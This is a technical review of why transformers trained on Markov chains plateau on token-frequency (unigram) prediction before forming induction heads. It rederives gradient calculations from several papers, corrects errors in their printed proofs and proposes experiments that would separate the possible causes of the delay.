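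| Train on unigram-only chains first, then only on doubly stochastic ones | Whether a model that already has the unigram strategy learns bigrams later than an untrained one |

Only the last comparison separates the effect of the unigram strategy from the effect of the training data. In experiment two, the unigram-only sequences keep producing gradients throughout training, which could slow learning even if having the unigram strategy does not. If a model that starts with the unigram strategy takes longer to learn on purely doubly stochastic data than an untrained model, the strategy itself is an obstacle. If it takes less time, the strategy helps, and the delay in experiment two must come from the continued presence of the unigram-only data. The size of the model's weights when the data is switched would need checking, since larger weights can also speed up or slow down learning.

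A repaired version of experiment one would come closer to the original question. With two states, one can choose the long-run share of state 0, called π, separately from the difference between the rows, called λ. The staying probabilities are then

λ + (1 − λ)π for state 0, and λ + (1 − λ)(1 − π) for state 1.

Setting λ = 0.5 and π = 0.8 gives the first chain above, with staying probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Changing π to 0.5 makes both staying probabilities 0.75. An experimenter could train one model with π fixed at 0.5 and another with π varying between sequences, while drawing λ from the same distribution for both. If π stays between one third and two thirds, any λ from −0.5 to 1 gives valid probabilities. Including negative values is important because otherwise a model could do fairly well by always giving extra probability to the last token it saw.

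This design would keep the difference between the rows the same, but not the gain from bigrams, which was 0.106 nats for the first of those chains and 0.131 for the second. Matching the gain exactly would require a slightly smaller λ for the symmetric chain, with staying probabilities of about 0.726. If models trained without a unigram signal learned faster both when the row difference was matched and when the gain was matched, a stronger bigram signal would be an unlikely explanation. The range of π also limits the unigram signal to less than 0.06 nats, so detecting a small delay would take many seeds.

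### Related changes to the data

Gibson and colleagues made a more targeted change to the training data, but it removed a different signal. They trained their simplified attention-only transformer to predict only the token after the end of each sequence. After generating each sequence, they redrew its second-to-last token. This breaks the link between that token and its neighbours but barely affects the overall token frequencies, so the unigram signal remains.

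The link matters because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to a state after two steps. With ten states, the ten return probabilities sum to about 1.08 on average, compared with 1 for independent draws from the stationary distribution. The second-to-last token therefore weakly predicts the next one, and training on this signal leads the first layer to attend to the previous token. On normal data, that attention grew in proportion to training time. With the token redrawn, it grew in proportion to the square of training time, much more slowly at first. The second layer's tendency to match tokens still grew in proportion to time, as the theory predicted.

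Early in training, most of the gradient to the first layer comes through a direct route from that layer to the output. This route carries token frequencies during the plateau, and the finished induction head does not use it. A part of the network that serves only the unigram solution can therefore help build the induction head. This does not contradict experiment two, because the route can be useful even if extra unigram-only data is not. But calling the unigram solution an obstacle oversimplifies the whole process.

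*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied token frequencies and the dependence between tokens separately. It generated each training set from one fixed Markov chain over a large vocabulary and controlled how often pairs of tokens repeated within a sequence. When all rows of the chain's transition table were the same, so that the chain's next token did not depend on the current one, no induction heads formed according to the study's main measure, even at the highest rate of repetition. Some other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour in those runs.

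Where tokens did depend on each other, the shape of the frequency distribution mattered only near the boundary between settings that produced induction heads and settings that did not. In one such setting, heads formed only when the frequencies were Zipfian (a few tokens very common and most rare, as in natural language) and the tokens fell into categories with similar rows.

The induction heads formed in the data with uneven frequencies, which is the opposite of what one would expect if uneven frequencies were always an obstacle. In that data, which is Zipfian with categories, knowing the current token reduces uncertainty about the next one by about 3.3 bits, from 9.5 to 6.2. In the matching data with uniform frequencies, the reduction is about 6.7 bits, from 13.3 to 6.5. As in the two-state example, the current token explains more when frequencies are even, so a larger gain from knowing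 it does not explain why the heads formed in the uneven data.

However, the result has limited bearing on the Markov task. With one fixed chain per training set, a model can store the token frequencies in its weights and doesn't have to count them in each sequence. The experiment also measured only whether induction heads had formed by the end of training, not how long they took. Uneven frequencies could help heads form at all in a borderline case but still delay them in an easier one.

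### Less delay does not mean no plateau

Bigram learning is still sudden when the unigram signal is removed. In the blog post, the models that Edelman and colleagues trained only on doubly stochastic chains had one sudden drop in loss instead of two. They skipped the early drop from uniform guessing to unigrams and went straight from roughly uniform predictions to the bigram strategy. Their attention at the end of training showed an induction head. They also predicted chains from the original distribution well, although they trained on only a narrow part of it.

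The unigram strategy cannot cause the wait before that single drop, because for these models it is no better than uniform guessing. Something else must cause the wait, and it presumably contributes to the plateau on ordinary chains as well. That plateau could then combine the time a two-layer circuit needs in any case with an additional delay from the unigram signal. Experiment two is evidence for this additional delay but does not show how large it is on ordinary chains.

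The wait on doubly stochastic data is consistent with how the two layers depend on each other. In the NeurIPS paper's minimal model, the first layer receives no gradient until the second has begun to match tokens. Unigram-only chains never train the first layer to attend to the previous token, but they do contribute to the second layer's early learning, so in this model they are not purely a distraction.

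## Deriving what unigram and bigram data teach each layer

Edelman and colleagues support their experiments by calculating the first two steps of gradient descent on a minimal model, which keeps only the parts of a transformer that an induction head needs. In the NeurIPS version, the first step trains the second layer, and nearly all of its signal comes from token frequencies. The second step trains the first layer, mostly on token pairs. This explains the order in which the transformer learns. But it also makes unigram data useful early in training, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such data delay bigram learning.

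### The minimal model

The model has two sets of weights. The vector v controls the first layer and has one number v_d for each distance d, so v_0 belongs to a position's own token and v_1 to the token before it. The k × k matrix W controls the second layer. To predict what follows the current token a, the model works in three stages:

1. At every position i, the first layer averages the tokens up to and including i. The token d steps back gets a weight proportional to exp(v_d), and the weights sum to one. Call the total weight on token b m_i(b).
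2. The second layer gives position i the score Σ_b W_ab m_i(b).
3. The logit of token s is the sum of the scores of all positions that hold s. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

For the **bigram strategy**, W is the identity matrix, v_1 is large and the rest of v is zero. Nearly all of the weight in m_i then falls on the previous token, so a position scores about 1 if its predecessor is token *a* and about 0 otherwise. The logits count how often each token followed *a* earlier in the sequence.

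In the **unigram strategy**, all entries of W are equal. The weights in m_i sum to one, so every position gets the same score and the logits are proportional to the token counts. This is true for any v, so changing the first layer does not change the output.

The logits are counts, whereas a softmax recovers probabilities from their logarithms. The resulting error is small if the logits are scaled correctly and the frequencies are not too uneven. For frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25, logits of twice the frequencies give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

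### Step one trains the second layer on token frequencies

All weights start at zero, so the model predicts 1/k for every token. If the current token is a, the gradient of the loss on the logit of s is 1/k − P_as. Raising W_ab raises that logit by the sum of m_i(b) over all positions that hold s. With v = 0, m_i(b) is just the share of b among the tokens so far, which is close to π_b in a long sequence. About Tπ_s of the T positions hold s, and the current token is a with probability π_a. Multiplying these together and summing over s gives

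gradient on W_ab ≈ T π_a π_b (1/k − Σ_s P_as π_s).

The vector v gets no gradient at all. With W = 0, every score is zero whatever the first layer does.

The sum Σ_s P_as π_s is the probability that the token after a matches a token picked at random from the chain's long-run distribution. If it is above 1/k, token frequencies help predict what follows a, and gradient descent raises row a of W.

Take the two-state chain with staying probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, which spends 0.8 of its time in state 0. After a 0, the match probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. After a 1, it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Per token of sequence length, the upward push on each entry is:

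- W_00: 0.64 × 0.24 = 0.154
- W_01: 0.16 × 0.24 = 0.038
- W_10: 0.16 × (−0.06) = −0.010
- W_11: 0.04 × (−0.06) = −0.002

The diagonal entry of W for the common state gets by far the largest update, because a common token is likely to be the current token and also makes up most of every average m_i. W therefore moves towards the identity even though the first layer isn't yet attending to previous tokens.

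When two-state chains are drawn uniformly at random, each state is equally likely to be the more common one. Edelman and colleagues integrate over all such chains and find an average gradient of (5/12 − (2/3) ln 2)T ≈ −0.045T on the diagonal and ((5/3) ln 2 − 7/6)T ≈ −0.011T off it. Redoing the integrals confirms both values. After the step, W is the sum of a constant matrix and a multiple of the identity about three times as large. The constant part gives the unigram strategy, and the identity part is the second layer of an induction head.

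Unigram-only chains also push the diagonal entries up faster than the others. For two states, direct integration gives a push of 1/15 on the diagonal and 1/60 off it, again a ratio of about four to one. The printed proof gets 1.6 to one because it replaces π_a π_b with 1/k² when averaging the off-diagonal entries. Its conclusion that the diagonal grows faster is still correct.

For doubly stochastic chains, every π_s is 1/k. The match probability is then Σ_s P_as / k, which equals 1/k because each row sums to one, so the bracket in the gradient is zero for every such chain. Edelman and colleagues point out that in a mixture of doubly stochastic and unigram-only chains, nearly all of the first step's gradient therefore comes from the unigram-only chains.

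Only the part of the gradient proportional to T vanishes, though. The average m_i includes the previous token with a weight of 1/(i + 1), so it contains a little bigram information. For doubly stochastic two-state chains at T = 100, summing these contributions exactly gives the diagonal an advantage of about 1.0 over the off-diagonal entries, compared with about 3.4 from the main term for random chains. A model trained only on doubly stochastic chains can therefore still start learning, but from an initial signal roughly 30% as strong.

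### Step two trains the first layer on token pairs

The constant part of W still has no effect on v. The identity part gives position i a score proportional to m_i(a), the weight that position i's average puts on the current token a. Raising v_d moves weight towards the token d steps back. This lowers the loss if the tokens d steps after a are also likely to come next.

Averaged over sequences, the upward pull on v_d is proportional to

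Σ_u Σ_s π_u² P_us ((P^d)_us − π_s),

where (P^d)_us is the probability of going from u to s in d steps. The factor π_u appears twice because both the current token and the token d steps back have to be u. For the previous token, d is 1 and the bracket becomes P_us − π_s. The pull on v_1 then depends on how far the true next-token probabilities depart from the overall frequencies.

A unigram-only chain has no such departure, so the pull on v_1 is zero. For random two-state chains, Edelman and colleagues get an average pull of 7/2 − 5 ln 2 ≈ 0.034, which a separate calculation confirms. They prove that the pull is positive for doubly stochastic chains but do not give its size. For two-state doubly stochastic chains, the pull is (2a − 1)²/4, where a is the probability of staying in the same state. Its average over a uniformly random a is 1/12 ≈ 0.083, roughly two and a half times the average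 for random chains.

The table lists the pushes on the weights for two-state chains. A positive number means the weight grows. Edelman and colleagues calculate the values for random chains down to v_2, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Weight | Random chains | Unigram-only chains | Doubly stochastic chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, diagonal (times T) | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0 |
| W, off-diagonal (times T) | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0 |
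| v_0, own token | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0 |
| v_1, previous token | 0.034 | 0 | 0.083 |
| v_2 | −0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| v_3 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.050 |

One entry contradicts the printed proof, which gives the pull from unigram-only chains as zero at every distance. The proof's argument holds only for distances of one or more. At distance zero the pull is positive, because the current token is probably a common one and therefore likely to appear again. The proposition's claim that v_1 grows fastest in any mixture is therefore too broad. With two states, v_0 grows faster than v_1 if fewer than two sevenths of the chains are doubly stochastic. The experiment with 75% doubly stochastic chains is well above this threshold.

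Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) reach a similar result with a more general argument in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. In their simplified two-layer transformer, the gradient of the first layer's attention computes the chi-squared mutual information between pairs of tokens, a measure of dependence that is zero for independent tokens. Information about a token can only be lost along a chain, so the measure is largest for the token's true parent, which in a Markov chain is the token just before it. Tokens in unigram-only data are independent, so the first layer can't learn from that data to attend to the previous token.

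### Why the second step takes longer

The gradient on W grows in proportion to T because every position adds about the same amount, while the gradient on v grows only with the logarithm of T. Position i spreads its attention over i + 1 tokens, so changing one weight in v shifts only a small share of that attention, and the contributions add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + .... The gradient on v is also proportional to the identity part of W, so it stays weak while W is small.

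The first layer also has to change more. At a position with about 100 tokens to attend to, v_1 has to exceed the other weights by about ln 99, or 4.6, to give the previous token half of the attention. Almost any tilt in W is enough to start training v, but the bigram counts aren't clean until v_1 is large.

Edelman and colleagues express the same difference through step sizes. A first step of order 1/T is enough for the second layer, while the first layer needs a step of order one. The proposition requires a second step of order T, which fits a smaller first step. If the first step is only of order 1/T², W stays so small that the second step has to be T times larger to compensate.

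Once v_1 starts to grow, the two layers reinforce each other. If the first layer gives the previous token a share w of its attention, training on doubly stochastic two-state chains pushes the diagonal of W ahead of the other entries by about wT/12. This signal was almost absent at the start. A larger diagonal then makes v_1 grow faster. This feedback would produce a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop, with or without a unigram strategy. In their blog post, Edelman and colleagues write that they suspect this coupling is at least partly responsible for the plateaus and sudden transitions.

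It is less certain how well this order carries over to full transformers. The preprint describes the evidence that they learn the second layer first as "not so clear". In the simplified transformer of Gibson and colleagues, where the first layer has a direct route to the output, both layers learned from the start. The minimal model has no such route, and the result that v gets no gradient in step one depends on its absence.

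### An alternating pattern in the position weights

The pulls on v alternate with distance, which is a prediction we can test in a real transformer. For doubly stochastic two-state chains, the pull on v_d is λ^(d+1)/4, where λ = 2a − 1 is the difference between the rows of the transition table. The chain tends to stay in its current state when λ is positive and to switch when λ is negative.

A match at any distance is useful evidence in a chain that tends to stay in the same state, but in a chain that tends to switch, a match one or three steps back is useful and a match two steps back is misleading. Averaged over both kinds of chain, the effect stays positive at odd distances and cancels at even ones. The first layer should therefore begin to attend to the tokens one, three and five steps back, although only the previous token matters for the final solution.

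Edelman and colleagues report this pattern in trained models in both versions of the paper. In the preprint, they find it in the full transformer shortly before the second drop in loss. The same faint pattern is already visible in the two-state model's position weights during the plateau. The preprint numbers the weights from one, so its "even" coordinates are the odd distances here. In the NeurIPS version, they expect a careful analysis of the second step to recover the pattern, and the formula above does so for two states.

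Finding this pattern in a transformer is good evidence that its first-layer gradients are similar to the minimal model's, because the minimal model was not built to produce it. The pattern also shows that the transformer's first layer is already learning from token pairs during the plateau, but not how fast the layer would have learned without a unigram signal.

### The preprint's argument for a delay

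In the preprint, where they analyse an earlier form of the minimal model, Edelman and colleagues do propose a way for the unigram strategy to hold back the first layer. This version has no softmax in the first layer, so each v_d multiplies its token directly and the weights need not sum to one. All entries of W and v start at the same positive constant. Training uses a margin loss, which penalises the model unless the correct token's logit exceeds each of the others by a set amount. With a large enough margin, the penalty always applies and the loss is linear in the logits.

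For two-state chains, Lemma 3.1 gives W the same tilt as in the later version, with the same averages of 0.045 and 0.011. But v now gets a gradient in the first step too. For a sequence of length t, the push on v_d is proportional to

(t − d)(t − d + 1) × (E[Σ_s π_s²] − 1/2).

The expected value in the second bracket is the probability that two tokens far apart in a sequence match. It averages 2 − ln 4, or about 0.614, so the bracket is about 0.114. The push is largest for v_0, the position's own token, and shrinks with distance.

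In this model, putting all the weight on v_0 while W is constant gives exactly the unigram strategy. The preprint concludes that the second layer, until it aligns, slows the first layer and biases it towards the simpler solution. It conjectures that "the same mechanism, perhaps manifested differently" explains the stages in full transformers, but does not test this directly.

Corollary A.2 repeats the calculation for chains with two equal staying probabilities. Both states are then equally common, the bracket is zero, and the strong preference for v_0 disappears. Edelman and colleagues connect this with their finding that transformers trained with little unigram signal do not stay long on a plateau. The smaller term that remains is printed as negative because of an algebra slip, but recalculating it gives a positive term that grows with the logarithm of t. The main term still disappears.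 W still tilts towards the identity on these chains, but the push on it is of a lower order in t.

Several things weaken the conjecture. The preference for a position's own token is slight, since at t = 100 the push on v_0 is only 2% larger than the push on v_1. It arises mainly because fewer positions have a token further back. Also, with a constant W, any positive v gives a version of the unigram strategy in this model. The drift towards v_0 therefore changes how the model counts tokens, from counting later ones more heavily when the weights in v are equal to counting all of them about equally when v_0 is large.

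In the second step, the previous token overtakes anyway. The part of the gradient that comes from the tilt in W is about 0.125 for v_1 and 0.102 for v_0, after correcting a sign in the printed expression. About 0.091 of each is a term from token frequencies that raises the weights at all distances equally. A softmax cancels any term that all weights share, which leaves the 0.034 and 0.011 of the NeurIPS version. Adding the softmax therefore removes most of the unigram signal from the first layer's gradient.

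The training curves do not fit the conjecture well either. Only the preprint's minimal model has the early bias towards v_0, but only the NeurIPS minimal model shows a clear unigram stage. This suggests that a visible unigram stage does not depend on the early bias, although the models' starting weights also differ, which confounds the comparison.

### Whether the calculation predicts a delay

The NeurIPS calculation explains why the model learns unigrams first. The step that moves W towards the identity also produces W's constant part, which is enough for the unigram strategy. The bigram strategy also needs v, which changes more slowly and can't start changing until W has. This explanation doesn't require the unigram strategy to delay bigram learning.

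In the experiment that mixed unigram-only chains into doubly stochastic ones, transformers trained on the mixture learned bigrams later than those trained on doubly stochastic chains alone, but the calculation suggests they should learn them at least as soon. With two states and T = 100, the diagonal of W has an initial advantage of about 1.0 when all the chains are doubly stochastic and about 2.0 when a quarter are unigram-only. Under plain gradient descent, the mixture's larger number of updates cancels out its weaker pull on v_1 per update.

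Unigram-only chains draw the first layer towards each position's own token. This extra pull on v_0 is the only effect in the minimal model that clearly would slow bigram learning, and it is probably too weak to explain the delay. With three states, as in the NeurIPS experiment, the pull on v_0 in the mixture is about a quarter of the pull on v_1. If the weights kept growing in that proportion, a position's own token would get only about 2% of the attention by the time the previous token got half.

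Learning the unigram strategy also changes later gradients. The calculation for step one assumes that the model still predicts 1/k for every token. If it instead predicts the long-run frequencies while its first layer still averages over all tokens, the main gradient term favouring the diagonal of W falls from 0.034 to about 0.004 per token for random two-state chains. The gradient on v_1, for a given W, falls only from 0.034 to 0.031.

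On ordinary chains, learning unigrams therefore removes most of the signal that was aligning the second layer but barely changes the first layer's signal. This loss could lengthen the plateau if W has not grown much by then. But it can't explain why the mixture models fell behind, because models trained only on doubly stochastic chains never receive that part of the signal.

The delay in the mixture experiment must then come from something that the two-step calculation leaves out. There are several candidates:

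- **Sampling error.** On a unigram-only chain, an induction head gives noisier estimates than the unigram strategy, so these chains would push the second layer away from matching once the head began to form. The effect disappears in the infinitely long sequences that the proof assumes.
- **The optimiser.** The calculation uses plain gradient descent on the average over all possible sequences, so it leaves out how AdamW responds to noisy gradients from small batches.
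- **The shape of the loss.** The calculation covers the start of training, but the plateau comes later. Varre and colleagues show that the unigram strategy can be a near-stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero.

Running the mixture experiment on the minimal model would narrow down these possibilities. Edelman and colleagues report it only for transformers. If the minimal model, trained with plain gradient descent, also learned later with the mixture, the interference would have to arise after the first two steps or from the finite length of the sequences. If it learned sooner, as the calculation suggests, the cause would be something found only in the transformer experiment, such as AdamW or the softmax in the second layer. The minimal model has only k² + T + 1 weights, so running the test over many seeds would take little compute.

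### How far two steps can be trusted

Two large steps are a rough approximation of the 2,000 or so small ones in the transformer runs. The first must be small enough to keep predictions close to uniform, while the second is large enough to finish training the first layer almost at once. Real training passes through all the intermediate stages, including the whole unigram plateau. Even after both steps, the output is a weighted sum of bigram and unigram counts, with about three quarters of the weight on bigrams and one quarter on unigrams for random two-state chains.

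The proof also keeps only the terms that dominate in very long sequences. At T = 100, the neglected terms still matter, as the 30% figure for doubly stochastic chains shows. Their stated size assumes that every transition probability stays above a fixed minimum. Random tables have no such minimum, and the proof's error bound grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. For doubly stochastic two-state chains, the exact sum shows that the neglected term grows as (log T)², faster than the stated bound but much slower than T.

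The results also cover limited kinds of data. The NeurIPS proposition applies to random chains with two states, or to mixtures of doubly stochastic and unigram-only chains with any fixed number of states. It does not cover the random three-state chains used in many of the experiments. The preprint's lemma covers only two states, and its proof that two steps reach the bigram strategy relies on changing the data between the steps. Varre and colleagues describe the theory as covering a single step on two-state chains, which understates both versions.

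Later proofs follow training for longer. Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent on their simplified transformer learns an induction head for Markov chains and brings the loss close to its minimum. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that gradient descent also learns an induction head in a different simplified two-layer model. Both results concern whether training reaches the right solution. Testing for a delay in either model would require comparing training time with and without a unigram signal, while keeping the strength of the bigram signal the same. The set-up of Nichani and colleagues is harder to use for this test because it draws the last input token uniformly at random instead of from the chain. Common tokens are then no more likely than rare ones to be the current token, which removes the link that tilted W towards the identity in step one.

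## Finding what else holds training on the plateau

The unigram strategy cannot be the only cause of the plateau, because training also plateaus for a long time on chains where counting tokens is nearly useless. Two other likely causes are that the loss is almost flat around a partial solution, even if that solution barely lowers the loss, and that attention layers are slow to learn which tokens matter. Both would delay bigram learning even if the unigram strategy did not.

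### A plateau with almost no unigram signal

The clearest case is the eight-state runs in the NeurIPS paper by Edelman and colleagues. At 100 tokens, predicting from token frequencies beats uniform guessing by only about 0.01 nats, while the bigram strategy beats it by about 0.2 nats. If the gain from counting tokens were the main cause of the plateau, it should have nearly vanished in these runs, but it did not.

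This result is weak evidence against the claim that unigrams delay bigrams. The paper plots only the 200-token run and gives no plateau length for either run. Eight states make the bigram strategy harder to use, since the model has to estimate 56 free probabilities instead of the 6 in a three-state chain. The attention circuit could therefore have taken longer to form, offsetting any time saved by weaker competition from unigrams. AdamW also rescales gradients, so even a gain of 0.01 nats can move the weights at nearly full speed if no other gradients compete with it.

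Two other results support the same conclusion. Edelman and colleagues report in their blog post that models trained on doubly stochastic chains, where the unigram signal is exactly zero, still learned bigrams in one sudden drop in loss after a wait. Gibson and colleagues used ten-state chains, where knowing the long-run frequencies lowers the loss by about 0.04 nats and knowing the whole transition table lowers it by about 0.37. Their models also stayed at the unigram solution for a long time before the loss dropped sharply.

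### Why partial solutions have almost no gradient

Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus by the shape of the loss around partial solutions. For any model that outputs next-token probabilities q, when the true probabilities are p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a weight θ is

∂L/∂θ = E[ Σ_s (q_s − p_s) · ∂ log q_s / ∂θ ].

The first factor is the prediction error. The second, called the score, is the change in the log-probability of token s when θ changes slightly. The gradient can be zero even if the errors are large, as long as they cancel on average.

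Take the two-state chain with staying probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, which spends 0.8 of its time in state 0. The unigram strategy always gives state 0 a probability of 0.8. After a 0 the true probability is 0.9, so the error is −0.1. After a 1 it is 0.4, so the error is +0.4. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the errors sum to

0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.

If changing a weight shifts the prediction by the same amount after either token, the two errors cancel and the weight's gradient is zero. The gradient could be nonzero only if the weight's effect depends on the current token.

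Varre and colleagues prove a general version. If the score depends only on the chain and the last few tokens, averaging over all earlier tokens replaces the true probabilities with the probabilities given those last few tokens alone. If the model already predicts these, the gradient is zero. For the unigram strategy, the score depends on the chain but not on any recent tokens, so the gradient is zero if the model predicts the long-run frequencies.

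They then build such solutions in a simplified two-layer transformer. The data are n-gram sequences, in which each token depends on the n − 1 tokens before it. In the full solution, the first layer has n − 1 heads, and head h copies the token h steps back. The second layer finds earlier positions with the same history and averages the tokens there. To get a k-gram solution, which uses only the last k − 1 tokens, they switch off the heads that copy from further back and remove the matching part of the second layer. A small change to either layer alone then has no effect, because the switched-off heads give the second layer nothing to use, and the second layer ignores anything they might copy.

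Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the gradient at these solutions:

‖∇L‖ = √c · E[ O(‖p_k − p̂_k‖²) ] + O(T √c e^(−c)).

Here T is the sequence length, c is the scale of the attention weights, p_k is the true next-token distribution given the last k − 1 tokens, and p̂_k is its estimate from counts. The first term comes from estimating p_k from a finite sequence. The second comes from softmax attention, which never focuses perfectly when the weights are finite. Both terms vanish as T and c grow together, so Varre and colleagues call the solutions near-stationary points.

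The mean squared error of a frequency estimated from T tokens shrinks only as 1/T. If c grows in proportion to T, as the paper assumes, the first term therefore falls as 1/√T, not exponentially as the paper states. The gradient still vanishes in the limit, but far more slowly, so the theorem gives a weaker guarantee for short sequences than the paper suggests.

The trigram runs of Varre and colleagues, which used two first-layer heads and sequences of 32 tokens over five symbols, are far from that limit. Five symbols make 25 possible pairs, so each pair appears only about once per sequence on average. The unigram and bigram plateaus still appeared, so the flat regions seem to exist at much shorter lengths than the theorem covers.

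The theorem does not determine which flat regions a run will visit. An extension shows that, under certain assumptions, a strategy that matches only the token two steps back is also near-stationary. On this kind of trigram data, that token should be about as useful as the previous one, but in the plotted run both heads learned to attend to the previous token first. The theorem also does not determine how long training stays near a solution, which is what matters for a delay.

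### What the theorem predicts when unigrams are useless

The near-stationary point remains even without the unigram signal. On doubly stochastic chains, the same weights still satisfy the condition for a zero gradient.

For unigrams, the result is stronger than the theorem. The construction switches off every head in the first layer and sets the product of the second layer's query and key matrices to zero. If both matrices are zero, the gradient is exactly zero for any data and any sequence length, because changing one matrix has no effect while the other is zero, and changes to the first layer don't affect the output.

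The missing circuit makes this region flat, whether or not counting tokens lowers the loss. A transformer trained on ordinary chains arrives near the region after its first drop in loss. One trained on doubly stochastic chains starts close to it, because an untrained model attends almost uniformly. Both then have to leave it. The theorem alone predicts that removing the unigram signal shortens training only by the time the first drop takes.

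How long training takes to leave the plateau depends on the curvature of the loss there and on gradient noise. Varre and colleagues mention both as possible means of escape but analyse neither. The curvature depends on the data, and because bigrams bring a larger gain on doubly stochastic chains, the loss should fall more steeply as training leaves the plateau on those chains.

This weakens the evidence from the preprint, where Edelman and colleagues found that models trained with little unigram signal learned faster and had no long plateau. They interpret this as the model skipping a distracting solution. A steeper exit from the same flat region would produce a similar result, but it would not explain why adding unigram-only chains to doubly stochastic ones delayed learning.

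### How training leaves the unigram solution

Gibson and colleagues directly analyse the exit from the plateau, as the model moves from unigrams to bigrams (in their terms, from one-point to two-point statistics). In their simplified attention-only transformer, two numbers describe most of this move. The first, δ, is how strongly the first layer's attention is biased toward the previous token. The second, β, is how strongly the second layer's attention is biased toward positions whose stored token matches the current one. Both are zero on the plateau, where the output is an equal mix of the three routes that deliver token frequencies.

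If we replace all sums over the sequence with long-run averages, the first term that changes the loss is the product βδ. The plateau is then a saddle point, where changing β or δ alone does not affect the loss but increasing both together lowers it. Making both negative would also lower the loss, so this first calculation does not explain why training always produces the induction head.

A more careful calculation adds two weak drifts:

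dβ/dt ≈ I · H_N / 3N and dδ/dt ≈ F₁ / 3N.

N is the sequence length, and H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, which grows like log N. I measures how far the rows of the transition table differ from the long-run frequencies. F₁ measures how much more often a chain returns to a state after two steps than independent draws would. I and F₁ are both positive on average, so both drifts move the model towards an induction head.

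The drifts shrink as sequences get longer, which agrees with the finding that the unigram solution is near-stationary. Because of these drifts, the model needs no chance fluctuation to leave the plateau, which fits the consistent pattern across the ten seeds of Edelman and colleagues. Once β and δ are large enough, the softmax turns further small changes into large shifts in attention, and the loss falls sharply.

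The second layer moves faster because H_N is about 7.5 at the 1,024 tokens used for this analysis, so that layer sets the timing. For a model trained only on the token after the end of each sequence, the transition time should grow in proportion to N / log N. For a model trained at every position, as in most other experiments on this task, the prediction is about 2N / (log N)², so going from 100 to 200 tokens would multiply the transition time by 1.5.

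Gibson and colleagues confirmed the N / log N rule in the simplified transformer and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP layer, using gradient descent with momentum. The rule for training at every position also held with plain stochastic gradient descent and simple relative position weights, but it did not capture all the effects of more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings. Edelman and colleagues trained their transformers with AdamW, so the formula cannot give the length of their plateau.

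The formulas show what to expect if nothing competes. F₁ shrinks as the number of states grows, from 0.17 for two or three states to 0.10 for eight and 0.08 for ten, so a plateau on eight-state chains is not surprising even though the unigram signal is tiny.

For two states, I equals 2λ²π(1 − π), where λ is the difference between the rows of the table and π is the long-run share of state 0. F₁ is the average of λ². Averaging over the two kinds of chain gives:

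| Quantity | Random chains | Doubly stochastic chains |
|---|---|---|
| I, which drives the second layer | 0.068 | 0.167 |
| F₁, which drives the first layer | 0.167 | 0.333 |

On doubly stochastic chains, the second layer should therefore learn about 2.5 times as fast and the first layer twice as fast. Most of the difference comes from λ², which is twice as large on average. So a theory in which the unigram strategy never interferes predicts a much shorter plateau when the unigram signal is gone.

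The same theory allows for some interference. The drift in β is proportional to the share of the output that comes through the second layer alone, which is one third on the plateau. Unigram-only chains, on which plain counting beats an induction head, could push the model to rely more on the direct route from the first layer, which would slow learning in the second layer. Training the simplified transformer on a mixture that includes unigram-only chains would show whether this happens.

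### Slow attention when a partial solution is available

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied plateaus on several algorithmic tasks. Their main model is a one-layer transformer that reads 16 numbers and outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output instead repeats the first number. The model learns to copy that number early, then stalls on the sums.

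Two unusual patterns appear within about 50 training steps. One is repetition bias, in which the model keeps repeating the same token. The share of outputs equal to the next output rises to about 0.8. The other is representation collapse, in which the model's internal vectors at different positions become nearly parallel. Excluding the first output, their average cosine similarity reaches about 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

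Both patterns appear only after training begins. They fade as the model learns to attend to the right numbers, and this begins while the loss is still almost flat, between roughly steps 50 and 150. Gopalani and Hu found the same two patterns early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models.

They then changed parts of the model to see which ones affected the plateau.

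| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start | Faster learning, with similarity peaking at about 0.6 |
| Multiply it by 0.5 or 0.2 instead | Slower learning, with longer repetition and collapse |
| Fix the embeddings and the attention layer's query and key weights at their trained values | No significant plateau, with similarity around 0.45 |
| Fix the attention layer's value and output weights as well | Slightly faster still, with similarity around 0.15 |
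| Fix the MLP, or the embeddings and output layer, at their trained values | Plateau, repetition and collapse all remain |

The model therefore spends most of the plateau learning where to attend. Softmax cannot be the cause, because the main model uses linear attention, which has no softmax. The copying step remained available in all of these runs, so a partial solution alone did not keep the model on the plateau.

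However, the interventions do not show why the model learns attention slowly. Supplying the right attention would remove the delay even if a partial solution were causing it. Testing for competition in this task would require removing the easy first output and checking whether the model learned the sums sooner.

Representation collapse is also hard to interpret in the Markov task. A model that uses the unigram strategy makes almost the same prediction at neighbouring positions, because one more token barely changes the counts. Its final internal vectors should be similar for that reason alone. High similarity on the unigram plateau would then be a result of the strategy, not a separate cause of the delay.

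### Slow attention without a useful partial solution

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) designed a task where training plateaus even though a partial solution would gain the model almost nothing. The model receives T random vectors, each with d components, and has to output a fixed linear function of the last one. It must learn both the function and which vector to use. While attention is uniform, the model can use only the average of all the vectors, which can explain only 1/T of the variance in the answer.

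Under mild assumptions, two numbers describe the learning. Let w be the progress on the function and a the extra attention score of the relevant vector. Near the start of training,

dw/dt = (1 + a) / (√d · T) and da/dt = w / (√d · T).

Both begin at zero, so attention gets no push until w has grown. After that each speeds up the other, and the loss eventually drops suddenly. The minimal model of Edelman and colleagues has a similar dependence between its two layers. The time needed to leave the plateau is about

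½ · √d · T · ln(ε · √d · T),

where ε sets how far the loss has to fall before the plateau counts as over. Doubling the sequence length slightly more than doubles the wait, and the wait also grows with the square root of the input dimension. In simulations, the measured length was almost exactly proportional to T and √d.

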